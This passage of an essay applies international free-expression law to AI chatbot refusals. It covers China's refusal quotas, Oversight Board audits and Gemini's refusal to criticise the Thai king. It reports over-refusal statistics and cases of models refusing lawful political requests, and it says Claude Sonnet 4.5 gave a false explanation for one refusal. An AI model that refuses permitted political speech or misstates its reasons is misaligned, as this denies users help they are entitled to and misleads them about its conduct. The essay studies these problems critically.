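The Öcalan decision offers some support to both sides. Facebook had restored the post before the Board ruled, so this easy case is weak evidence of whether the test can constrain a company that wants to keep a restriction. The effects on procedure were clearer. The appeal exposed the lost guidance, and the Board recommended that Facebook tell users why it had removed their posts, including whether a government had asked it to. Meta did this in 2024, three years later, according to the Board. That changed how the company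 treats users, not just its vocabulary. The test seems more useful for getting a company to disclose its rules than for deciding what those rules should be.

### From removed posts to refused requests

If the same user asked a chatbot to write the caption about Öcalan's isolation and it refused, Benesch's objections about aims would apply with little change. Like Meta, an AI provider has no national security of its own to protect and may have commercial reasons for its decision. Those commercial reasons matter most for image generators.

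The law is even less settled for AI. The closest dispute is about upload filters, which, like output filters, act before anyone can publish. But even a clear ruling on upload filters would leave open whether it matters that an output filter blocks a caption the user has never seen, rather than something the user has already made. The exception is a filter that a state requires. Kaye warned states against imposing filters on platforms because these were likely to amount to censorship before publication, and that concern applies equally to a filter inside a generator.

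Benesch's argument that companies govern public debate is weaker for a chatbot. When Facebook removed the Instagram post, it took the user's words away from an audience. A user whose chatbot refuses to write the caption is more like a customer whose ghostwriter declines a job. The UN Guiding Principles still apply to the chatbot's provider, but they only set out a responsibility to respect human rights. Benesch's case for full compliance depends on a power over public discussion that providers do not usually exercise in a private chatbot conversation.

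Necessity is harder to judge for a refusal than for a removal. The Board could read the post and see that it did not mention the PKK, but a reviewer of the chatbot's refusal has the request and no caption, and the model might write a different one each time. The milder measures also differ, since a social network can add a warning or restrict a post to adults, while a chatbot can ask what the caption is for, or write about the prison conditions and openly decline to recommend a hunger strike.

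The remedy also changes. Facebook could restore the post exactly as it was, but an AI provider that admits a mistake has nothing to restore. It can correct the filter or retrain the model, which helps future users, and invite the affected user to ask again. A correction ten weeks later would be useless to someone who made the request on the eve of a protest.

However, outsiders can study a generator's errors more easily than a social network's. douek argues that there are too many posts for it to be practical to review every decision individually, and that human rights law has not yet adapted to judging whole systems. The same is true of refusals, but anyone with access to a chatbot can send it the same request about many prisoners or presidents and compare the answers, as the Oversight Board did with ten models in 2026. Nobody outside Facebook could have repeated its moderators' decisions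 in this way. Such tests show a pattern but not its cause, so a provider would still have to say whether it chose the pattern.

### Why "non-state actor" is too broad a category

Writers on human rights often call any person or body that is not a state a "non-state actor". Kaye's report records 29 submissions from "non-State actors", only one of them from a company. The term is adequate for counting submissions, but it is a poor guide to the duties each actor has. In the Öcalan case, it covers the PKK, which used violence; Facebook, which controlled what people could post on Instagram; and ARTICLE 19, which could only try to persuade.

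If an image generator stops making cartoons of a certain general because an armed group has threatened the provider's staff, the threat is a matter for the police. The UN Human Rights Committee requires states to protect people against attacks meant to silence them. It would make no sense to apply Article 19(3)'s requirement to use the least intrusive means to the group's threat.

If a pressure group has organised a petition against the cartoons, the state has almost the opposite duty, because the petition is itself expression under Article 19 and a government ban on it would have to pass the three-part test. The group has no control over the generator, so the provider can ignore the petition. If the provider gives in, the decision to refuse is its own.

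A payment company has more power than the petitioners. If it threatens to stop processing subscriptions unless the cartoons disappear, a provider that depends on card payments may have little choice but to comply. The UN Guiding Principles apply to the payment company because it is a business, and it has arguably contributed to the refusal. Yet the generator's users have no contract with it over the cartoons and may never learn that it was involved. It could reasonably publish its conditions and let the provider contest them, but it cannot hear appeals about individual pictures because it never saw them.

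If the provider's own staff decided to block the cartoons, the Oversight Board's version of the test fits best. The provider wrote the rule, controls the filter and deals with the user, so it can publish the rule, explain what the rule protects and reverse a mistake. When a payment company has pressed it to act, the provider should still do these things and tell users about the pressure if it can, but it cannot answer for the payment company's reasons.

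## China's rules: refusals ordered by a state

When a government orders a refusal, the three-part test applies directly to the government. China has written detailed orders of this kind, including the percentage of test questions a chatbot must decline.

However, China is not yet a party to the ICCPR. It signed the treaty on 5 October 1998 but had still not ratified it in 2026, according to CECC, a US congressional commission on China. Human Rights in China, an advocacy organisation, explains that the treaty's specific provisions therefore do not bind China, although a signatory must act in good faith and not defeat the treaty's purpose. That duty is too general to settle whether a chatbot may refuse a question. The UN Human Rights Committee cannot rule against Beijing as it ruled against Canada over Quebec's signs, so for China the three-part test is only a standard for outside criticism.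 The treaty does apply in Hong Kong, but China's AI rules cover only services offered to the mainland public.

### From a law to a refused question

Seven Chinese central government agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect that August. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It bans, among other things, content that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms "the nation's image", undermines national unity or spreads false information. Article 9 holds providers responsible, as producers of online content, for what their models generate. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report it to the authorities. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service and, for crimes, prosecution.

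Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. According to official figures cited in Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, 238 services completed the filing in 2024.

The current technical standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), gives providers measurable requirements. It is numbered GB/T 45654-2025 and has been in force since 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but officials use it to support filing and testing, so a provider that ignored it would probably struggle to get a service approved. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Baidu helped draft it, along with universities and a research institute of the police ministry.

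The standard lists 31 risks, beginning with those in Article 4, and sets a pass mark for each stage of development.

| What an assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type | 96% free of illegal or "unhealthy" material |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% free of it |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
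| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

Each of the two refusal tests draws on a bank of at least 500 questions, which the provider updates every month. Providers may face heavier demands in practice. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2024 report that the regulator wanted 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

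Suppose a student in Shanghai asks a chatbot who Liu Xiaobo was. Liu called for an end to single-party rule, won the Nobel Peace Prize and died a prisoner. The Interim Measures ban incitement to subversion, and the standard repeats the ban and requires providers to collect at least 200 keywords for it. Neither document mentions Liu, so the provider has to decide whether to put his name on the list. If it does, engineers can remove pages about him from the training data, fine-tune the model to decline questions about him, and set an output filter to catch his name.

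The student may then get an apology, a vague answer or a false one. Pan and Xu report that one Chinese model described Liu as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. A filter might also block an answer after the model has written it. Ball and Hackemann recount that *Financial Times* journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large finish an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

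The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator, checks compliance through audits and campaigns. Pan and Xu quote its report on a 2025 campaign, in which it credited companies with blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content" more accurately. In September 2026, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) that the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items in another campaign, and that Qwen, Doubao, Yuanbao and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data and output. Xinhua described the targets as false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, and did not mention political criticism.

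### Clear percentages, unclear rules

The Interim Measures meet the legality requirement's demand for access, since anyone can read them, but they do much worse on precision. Quebec's shopkeepers knew what "solely in French" meant, but nobody can work out in advance which facts harm a nation's image. Facts about a famine or air pollution might. The standard specifies exactly how often a model must refuse, but it is hardly clearer than the law about which questions the model must refuse.

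The real rules are in the keyword lists and question banks, which providers write themselves and may revise every week. The State Administration for Market Regulation requires providers to disclose the limitations of their services and to announce that they will suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy material. It does not require them to publish the lists. The student can therefore learn that certain questions may get them suspended, but not which ones. Officials also have the wide discretion that the legality requirement is meant to prevent, because an auditor can always find that a list was too short.

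Many of the 31 risks match an aim in Article 19(3). Rules against defamation or the unauthorised use of someone's likeness protect the rights of others, and Article 20 covers incitement to ethnic hatred. A filter for those risks could pass the test if the rule behind it were clear and narrow. Protecting the socialist system or the national image is not in itself such an aim. A state may defend itself against violent overthrow on grounds of national security, but General Comment 34 rules out using Article 19(3) to silence advocates of multi-party democracy. Liu was one, so a refusal to discuss his ideas fails at this stage.

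It would fail on necessity too. The state would have to show a direct and immediate connection between the answer and a threat, but the standard includes no step for checking whether one exists. Providers sort questions into banks before any user has asked them. This can produce absurd refusals. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. A label or a correction would be milder than a refusal and would address many worries about false information, and China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

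The best argument for the standard is its last test, which limits over-refusal. The model should refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to elicit illegal material, and must answer everything else. The bank of questions it may not refuse has to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a provider cannot pass by blocking every mention of politics. But the test counts only refusals, so reciting the official account of an event still counts as answering. Like OpenAI's measure of wrongful refusals, the test also depends on the rule-maker's own view of which refusals are wrong.

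### How often Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had suppressed on social media. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations with almost every model. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%.

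DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, versus 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models in that comparison. Some of these answers disputed the question, some left out the main fact, and some were made up, like the description of Liu as a Japanese scientist. Someone who has never heard of Liu has no reason to doubt that description.

The gap might have causes other than the law, such as censored training text, weaker technology or different customers. If censored training text explained the gap, Chinese models should refuse much more in Chinese than in English. Both Chinese and American models refused more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If weaker technology or different customers explained it, Chinese models should also have done badly on harmless questions, but the gap shrank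 considerably on 30 less sensitive questions.

Release dates are weaker evidence that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect, but it also came out of academic research, which might explain its lower refusal rate. Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and does not prove causation. Still, regulation is the most likely main cause, because the law requires refusals, the regulator reports enforcing it, and the refusals are concentrated on the topics it covers.

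Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), in a report for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, tested eight models with 64 English prompts on controversial subjects from around the world. They asked for abstract arguments in 24 prompts and Facebook posts in 40, and sent each prompt to each model once. Alibaba's Qwen answered 53% of the prompts, the lowest share of the eight. DeepSeek answered 80%, the same share as OpenAI's GPT-5 and more than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which answered 73%.

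DeepSeek's total does not show how its refusals varied by topic. The six American and French models answered every request for an abstract argument. Qwen answered 75% of these requests and DeepSeek 79%, and every argument they refused concerned a topic that is sensitive in China. The percentages are rough because there were only 24 such prompts, of which Qwen refused about six and DeepSeek five, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. A general test of political openness can easily miss a restriction this specific. In a separate chapter of the same report, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro drew their questions from news headlines and recorded no outright refusals by DeepSeek, though it resisted writing posts that accused China of destabilising the Middle East.

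Neither study is a good guide to the current standard, because three of Pan and Xu's four Chinese models date from 2023, and Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues published their results the month before the standard took effect.

### Tools that work for any censor

Chinese providers could use existing techniques to comply. Ball and Hackemann argue that researchers working on alignment, which aims to make AI systems follow human intentions and values, are unintentionally building "a censor's toolkit". A method for training a model to withhold bomb-making instructions works equally well for withholding the history of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Better safeguards against misuse therefore also make better censorship possible, and the result depends on who chooses the values.

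Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that governments have other means of censorship, such as banning a model outright, as China has done with Western ones. Alignment research did not create the wish to censor, but it does reduce the drawbacks of censorship. A ban deprives a country of a useful product, whereas a well-aligned model lets a government keep the product and remove its political content. They do not want the research to stop, because unaligned systems can cause serious harm. They call for outside audits, competition among models and better public awareness.

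The three-part test gives little weight to the technique used to restrict a model, but the technique determines where the restriction applies. An output filter on Alibaba's servers affects only people who use those servers. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so copies of the weights include the trained refusal, though others can undo it with further training. Facts that engineers removed from the data before the original training are harder to recover because the model never learned them.

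### When the weights leave China

Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of their models, so a university in Kenya could run Alibaba's Qwen on its own computers. If the model declined to write an argument for Taiwanese independence, no Chinese official or Alibaba filter would be involved. When Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues used Qwen through a Google service rather than through Alibaba, it still refused requests.

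Chinese law does not require that refusal, because Article 2 of the Interim Measures limits them to services for the public in mainland China. The refusal began as a state-ordered restriction, but Alibaba chose to apply it to people the order does not cover, so in Kenya it is better described as a company restriction. Under the UN Guiding Principles, Alibaba could cite local law as an excuse for what it does in Shanghai, but not in Nairobi.

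Alibaba's likely reason is cost. Ball and Hackemann suggest that providers may apply the strictest country's rules everywhere to avoid training a version for each region. Saving money is not an aim listed in Article 19(3), and Alibaba could take a milder measure by keeping political restrictions in a filter for its mainland service and publishing weights without them. That might be difficult because the Chinese standard measures a model's output before any filter is applied. China's government therefore bears some responsibility for refusals abroad, even though its law does not require them.

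The university also has a part in this, because it can test the model, retrain it, choose another or warn its students. A company that builds a product on Qwen has the same options and more reason to use them, because its customers may not know which model they are using. Pan and Xu mention such concerns about GeoGPT, a Qwen-based chatbot for geologists.

Chinese censorship can also affect models built by non-Chinese companies. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of it in every model tested and warned that it could expose Chinese speakers abroad to information control designed for people in China. Fortune (2026) described similar concerns about Chinese state media in training data, but noted that the research did not show Beijing deliberately manipulating American models. No provider chose these effects, so they are closer to unintended refusals. American models had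 low refusal rates in Pan and Xu's study, so the effects seem to cause few outright refusals, though they may still slant the answers.

### Pressure without an order to refuse

India and the United States, unlike China, have ratified the ICCPR, and both have pressured providers without listing forbidden answers. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described Modi's policies that way, and a minister accused Google of breaking Indian law. On 1 March India's technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to the public. After an outcry from start-ups, the ministry replaced it two weeks later with a version that did not require permission.

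The first advisory was milder than China's rules but arguably did worse on the legality requirement. Officials' statements about whom it covered contradicted its plain wording, and its legal force was uncertain. No provider could tell when a model had been tested enough. The safest response was to stop the model from answering questions about Modi. A court would find that refusal hard to review because the advisory never asked for it.

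The American order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Donald Trump signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only truth-seeking, ideologically neutral language models. It treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers should not build into answers. It does not regulate chatbots' answers to the public. A government may choose its own tools, much as a bank may limit its customer-service bot to banking, so the order alone restricts very little expression.

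A provider may change its public model to win federal contracts, since maintaining a separate version for the government costs money. Ball and Hackemann already see growing pressure from the Trump administration on companies to remove instructions about diversity from their models. If a provider did this in its public model, users would face a company restriction that reflects a government's preference, and they would need to see the contract terms to know how much of the change the government had requested.

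## Refusals to criticise foreign rulers

In March 2026 the Oversight Board asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for a protest flyer criticising the King of Thailand. The model refused, replying that it could not generate content that criticised the king or "violates lèse-majesté laws", which make it a crime to insult a monarch. The request came from Australia, where the flyer would have been legal. Chinese regulations are a likely explanation when a Chinese model refuses to discuss Liu Xiaobo, but there is no evidence that any government or company ordered Gemini to protect the Thai king. This makes the three-part test awkward to apply, because applying it means identifying the rule behind a restriction and the purpose of that rule.

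### What the Oversight Board tested

The flyer was one of 14,000 requests in the study of political speech that the Oversight Board published in July 2026. The Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and asked each of them for seven things:

- a protest flyer criticising a ruler or institution;
- a limerick satirising the same target;
- three yes-or-no opinions, on whether the target had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to protest against it;
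- an argument that violence against the target was justified;
- a satirical limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

The requests covered ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey have laws against criticising the authorities and actively enforce them. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or hardly enforce them. For each jurisdiction, the Board chose four targets: a high office, a named leader, an institution or ruling party, and the government in general. It made every request five times because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Technical failures affected 476 requests, leaving 13,524 responses.

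To examine the models themselves rather than the apps that companies build on them, the Board used Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, switched off the services' extra safety filters, and told each model only to be a helpful assistant and follow the user's instructions exactly. The refusals it recorded therefore probably came from the models' training. Software sorted the responses, and its labels matched those of human reviewers for 97% of a test sample. Evasions counted as refusals, so a flyer that praised the king would have counted as one.

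### Where the models refused more

| Request | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyers and limericks | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Content about violence | 94% | 92% |

Only the flyers and limericks show a significant gap. The refusal rate for China was 45%, a figure from the study that Calvert (2026) highlights in *Chilling Political Dissent*. After adjusting for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Oversight Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions. The confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the gap is very likely real but its size is uncertain, as expected with only ten jurisdictions.

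In the other two rows, refusal rates were similar whichever country the user named, as one would expect if a provider had decided that its model should not endorse politicians or justify violence. The Board thinks developers' choices largely determine whether a model gives political opinions. A general rule against political flyers should also have produced similar rates, but the rates for flyers differed by country, which suggests that the gap did not come from such a rule.

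The average also hides wide differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board shortens to "Claude Sonnet 4", refused 16% of the flyers and limericks about permissive jurisdictions and 59% of those about restrictive ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick went from 0% to 30%, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none at all. (Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, but had no role in the study, according to the Board.)

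Some of the other figures for individual models contradict each other. According to the Board's text, Gemini 3 Flash refused no flyers or limericks, but in a table comparing Taiwan with the other permissive jurisdictions, it refused 25% of those about Taiwan. DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate across the permissive jurisdictions is 4% in the text and zero in the table. For GPT-5.2, the rate is 23% in the text but works out at about 31% from the table. Somebody probably mixed up the row labels, because swapping the Gemini rows with the DeepSeek rows, and GPT-5.2 with GPT-5 mini, makes the table agree with the text. Relabelling doesn't change the 14% average, so the aggregates are safer to rely on than most of the scores for single models.

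Taiwan is an exception to the pattern. People there can criticise their leaders freely, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the flyers and limericks about Taiwan, against 7.5% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. Taiwanese law cannot explain this, and Chinese censorship cannot explain it in any simple way, since the Chinese government has no reason to shield Taiwan's president from a hostile flyer. Perhaps models learn to avoid subjects that look contentious in their training data, and subjects can look contentious for reasons other than a repressive law.

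### Where the user seemed to be

The Oversight Board concludes that models extend repressive laws to people in free countries. It gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia, but a model will not help with their materials.

The flyer request doesn't quite test that. The Board told the model that there was a protest in Thailand, or whichever country the request concerned, and then asked for a flyer. The connection had an Australian address, but the Board's wording didn't mention Australia, so anyone reading the request would have guessed that the user was in Thailand and about to break Thai law. Demonstrators in Brisbane would presumably say that their protest was in Brisbane, and a model might treat them differently.

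Concern for the user's safety may therefore explain some of the refusals. The opinion questions offer some support for this. Of the 232 answers that said there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers about permissive governments. Most models also refused flyers more often than limericks, and a flyer is more likely to get its author arrested. But the limerick request didn't mention a protest, and the Board's overall result includes both kinds of request. The study is worth repeating with the user's location stated in the request.

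### Newer models and silent companies

Some models released since then still treat China differently. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in matched sets that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The same request might name Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or the invented towns of Kingsport and Fairhaven.

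Four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) refused 22.9% of the requests about China, none of those about a foreign democracy and 0.3% of those about invented places. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China and 24.0% of those about a foreign democracy. The requests were identical apart from the place, so general caution cannot explain these gaps. The American models also refused 15% of requests that involved organising other people, but 0.5% of those that merely expressed an opinion.

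This is better evidence than the Board's that the country itself matters, though it covers only one repressive country. The 22.9% is an average, so one or two of the four models may account for most of it. The requests were also in the first person, so a user asking about Beijing again seemed to be in danger there. Liu and colleagues say they cannot identify from their design why the models behave this way.

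A broader test of newer models leaves the question open. *Cross-National Audit* tested models on about 135 politically sensitive prompts for each of 37 countries, extending the same researchers' *Nature* study of state media in training data. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the prompts and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%. Models evidently still differ widely, but these totals combine free and repressive countries, and the prompts were questions rather than requests for protest material.

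The providers could say whether they have rules about foreign leaders, but they have said very little. Several companies did not immediately reply when the Associated Press asked about the Board's study (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*). Meta declined to comment to Fortune, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*).

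### The Thai law and Gemini's refusal

If a Thai court punished someone for handing out the flyer, the punishment would fairly clearly fail the three-part test. Thailand is a party to the ICCPR, and its lèse-majesté law is public. Protecting the king's reputation falls under a listed aim, the reputation of others. But the law fails on necessity and proportionality, because under General Comment 34 even heads of state are legitimately open to criticism, and an insult to a public figure is not enough to justify a penalty. The General Comment expresses concern about lèse-majesté laws by name. The Oversight Board goes a little further and calls laws that penalise criticism of authority incompatible with the treaty.

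However, Gemini's refusal was not an application of that law. No Thai official is known to have asked for it, and Google has not published a rule that would require it. Google, like the other five providers, tells users not to break local laws, but that rule covers what users do and doesn't require a model to enforce Thai law for everyone who mentions Thailand.

Gemini 3 Pro did not apply foreign law consistently either. It produced all five flyers against President Erdoğan, although Turkey also enforces laws against criticising its leaders. It refused four of five against the Saudi crown prince. The explanation in one refusal was that it could not make material criticising specific public figures or heads of state, yet it made all five flyers against President Trump and all five against King Charles. It seems unlikely that a policy team would write a rule that fits these results.

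Several other causes are possible. Training text alone can change a model's politics without anyone telling it what to refuse. In the *Nature* study, researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. According to Osmonbekov, the further-trained model's answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. This experiment measured slant rather than refusals.

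Fine-tuning for caution might also teach a model to defer to rules of any kind. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that models gave practical help with evading unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules in only 24.6% of cases. A provider might instead have decided privately that flyers about certain rulers weren't worth the legal risk. The Oversight Board suspects that fine-tuning causes the more consistent refusals and that weak associations in the training data cause some of the erratic ones. Nicolas Suzor, the Board member who helped lead the study, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking by companies could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

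### Why Gemini's own explanation is weak evidence

The law Gemini named may not be the real reason for its refusal. A language model generates the reason for a refusal in the same way as the rest of its text, without access to a record of its own training. Gemini may have produced this reason only because similar ones usually follow refusals.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a false explanation when it refused to produce a flyer against Erdoğan. It wrote that it could not target world leaders and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But the same model produced every flyer that the Oversight Board requested against Trump and King Charles. A user who saw only the Erdoğan refusal would have thought that the policy applied equally to all leaders.

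Researchers can check such explanations by changing one detail of a request. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the example of Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model judges this generous. If adding the word "secretly" changes the judgement, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

Claude's explanation fails this check because changing the leader changed the result, although according to the explanation the leader did not matter. Gemini's explanation does better. Gemini made the flyer against King Charles and usually refused the one against the Thai king, and its explanation mentioned a law that protects the Thai king. Its reasoning text also referred to such laws in nearly all the requests about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs.

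Researchers disagree about how much to trust explanations like this. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls them "questionably faithful" and adds that the usual checks work poorly on language models because the same request can produce different answers and reasons. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations help predict what a model will do in other cases. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. It seems fair to treat Gemini's explanation as a lead worth investigating.

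Even a faithful explanation would not be enough to answer the questions in the three-part test. If the association with lèse-majesté did trigger Gemini's refusal, Google's staff might have trained the model to respect such laws, or the model might have picked up the association from thousands of news reports about people Thailand had prosecuted. The explanation would be the same in both cases, but only the first would involve a rule that somebody had made.

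### Legality and aim without an author

If Google had a rule against criticising the Thai king, the refusal fails the legality requirement because Google kept the rule hidden. If there was no rule, the refusal also fails in a literal sense, because nothing authorised it. But this second finding isn't very informative, because it would apply equally to every accidental refusal, even one corrected within an hour, and it leaves the provider with no rule to redraft.

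Legitimate aim is even harder to establish, because an accidental refusal has no aim. One could cite the user's safety afterwards, but the test exists partly to stop governments from inventing justifications after the event. User safety also fits Article 19(3) poorly, because the article covers the rights of others and the person in danger here is the one who wants to speak. At most, the refusal might protect other people who would hand out the flyer.

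Calling the refusal censorship doesn't help much either. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) distinguishes censorship from other refusals by its link to the suppression of politically sensitive content, but describes telling them apart as "inherently challenging". The Oversight Board's term "censorship-by-proxy" would fit only if Gemini was acting on Thailand's behalf, which nobody has shown.

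The best solution is to judge what the provider does once it knows about the pattern. Google could not have published a rule that it didn't know its model was following, but it has been able to read about the pattern since July 2026. If a later Gemini model behaves the same way and Google leaves it alone, Google has made a decision, and one can ask for its rule and its reason. Whoever restricts expression bears the burden of proof, so if the provider doesn't know why its model behaves this way, that should count against the provider, not the user.

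Whatever caused the refusal, it fairly clearly fails the necessity part of the test, because Gemini had milder options. It could have written the flyer and warned that handing it out in Thailand is a crime. It could also have asked where the protest was. If Google had to obey Thai law inside Thailand, it could have limited the refusal to users there, much as social networks block a post in only one country. Even for a user in Bangkok, a warning would be milder than a refusal, because it leaves the choice with the person who bears the risk.

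### Whether notice and disclosure would help

The Oversight Board wants providers to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has led to a refusal or influenced an answer, and to name the jurisdiction and the restriction. Current practice falls far short of this. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which examined requests that models mostly declined, models gave an ethical reason in 70% of refusals, gave no reason in 23% and cited a policy in only 6%.

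Notice would work well for an output filter, because engineers wrote its rules and the filter can record which one a request triggered. A refusal that comes from training leaves no such record. If the model writes the notice itself, it may confidently name a country and a law, as Gemini did. Gemini's reply looks like the notice that the Board recommends, but it may be false. More notices of this kind could leave users worse informed.

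The provider should therefore base any notice on its own records. If it has none, it could say that the model declined and that no company policy required it to. The user would then know that it was worth rewording the request, trying a competitor or reporting a mistake, and would not think that Thai law applied in Australia.

The Board also asks providers to publish how they respond to government requests at every stage, from training to the released product, and to adopt policies for demands that conflict with human rights. Google, Meta and X already publish some figures on requests to remove content. If Google reported that Thailand had never asked it to change Gemini, outsiders could largely rule out a direct order, but not the possibility that Google had restricted Gemini in advance to avoid trouble. Lèse-majesté laws often have this effect because they make people cautious before anyone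 asks them to be.

Due diligence, in which the provider looks for and corrects harm to human rights, is the most promising remedy because it can begin before anybody knows the cause. Before releasing a model, a provider can test it with the Board's requests, swapping the countries and stating the user's location. Unlike the Board, it can also compare versions of the model from different stages of training. If the model starts treating requests about King Charles and the Thai king differently after a particular round of fine-tuning, engineers can look for the cause there. The provider can then remove the refusal or defend it, and if it defends it, there is finally a rule to publish and an aim to judge. The Board also wants providers to share such findings with businesses that build products on their models.

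A provider could close the gap by refusing flyers about every ruler, so closing it should not be the only aim. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 47.5% of the flyers and limericks about Chile, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, where criticising leaders carries little or no legal risk. Raising every country's refusal rate to Thailand's would treat rulers equally but give users less help. Providers would need to report a model's overall refusal rate as well as how much it varies between countries.

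All of this is voluntary. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board Says Leading AI Models Might Be Restricting Free Expression*, describes the Board as trying to extend its influence beyond Meta, but a regulator would have more power. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert contrasts this with the Board's study, in which the Board says it cannot determine the cause of what it found. The Commission's approach targets companies with an undisclosed objective. If Google never chose to protect the Thai king, it has no such objective, and the Commission's approach would not cover the refusal.

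## Chatbot usage policies on hate speech and disinformation

Most providers publish written rules on hate speech and disinformation in their usage policies, whereas nobody has found a written rule behind Gemini's refusal to criticise the King of Thailand. These policies are a provider's closest equivalent to Quebec's sign law, because anyone can read them and compare them with the three-part test.

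### Two reviews of the rules

*Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024) compared the policies of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with Article 19. The hate speech rules failed all three parts of the test. None defined precisely which groups it protected, and they went well beyond what the aims in Article 19(3) could justify. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama had the resources to check the disinformation rules only for legality, and the rules failed that part.

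The researchers also asked the chatbots for arguments and Facebook posts about disputes such as whether transgender women should compete in women's tournaments. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the requests and generally argued for one side but not the other. The researchers called this evidence anecdotal, and the models are now obsolete.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues repeated the exercise in their 2025 study, the one in which Qwen and DeepSeek refused to write arguments on topics sensitive in China. All 512 prompts were lawful but controversial, on subjects such as responsibility for the war in Ukraine and whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. An answer that contradicted the user's request counted as a refusal, but one that did what the user asked and added counterarguments did not. The researchers also scored each company's wider record on free expression, including its written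 rules, using a questionnaire worth up to 66 points. The two Chinese models came last overall. The other six scored as follows:

| Model | Prompts answered | Facebook posts written | Written rules (out of 16) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 11 | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 68% | 4 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73% | 58% | 7 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 85% | 4 | 58% |
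| Llama 4 | 95% | 93% | 3 | 58% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 95% | 93% | 4 | 46% |

Refusals had become less common since 2024. Anthropic's models went from answering 36% of prompts to 73%, Google's from 46% to 91%, and OpenAI's from 71% to 80%. The researchers had added prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But Claude had refused every request for a Facebook post in 2024 and now fulfilled more than half, which new prompts alone are unlikely to explain.

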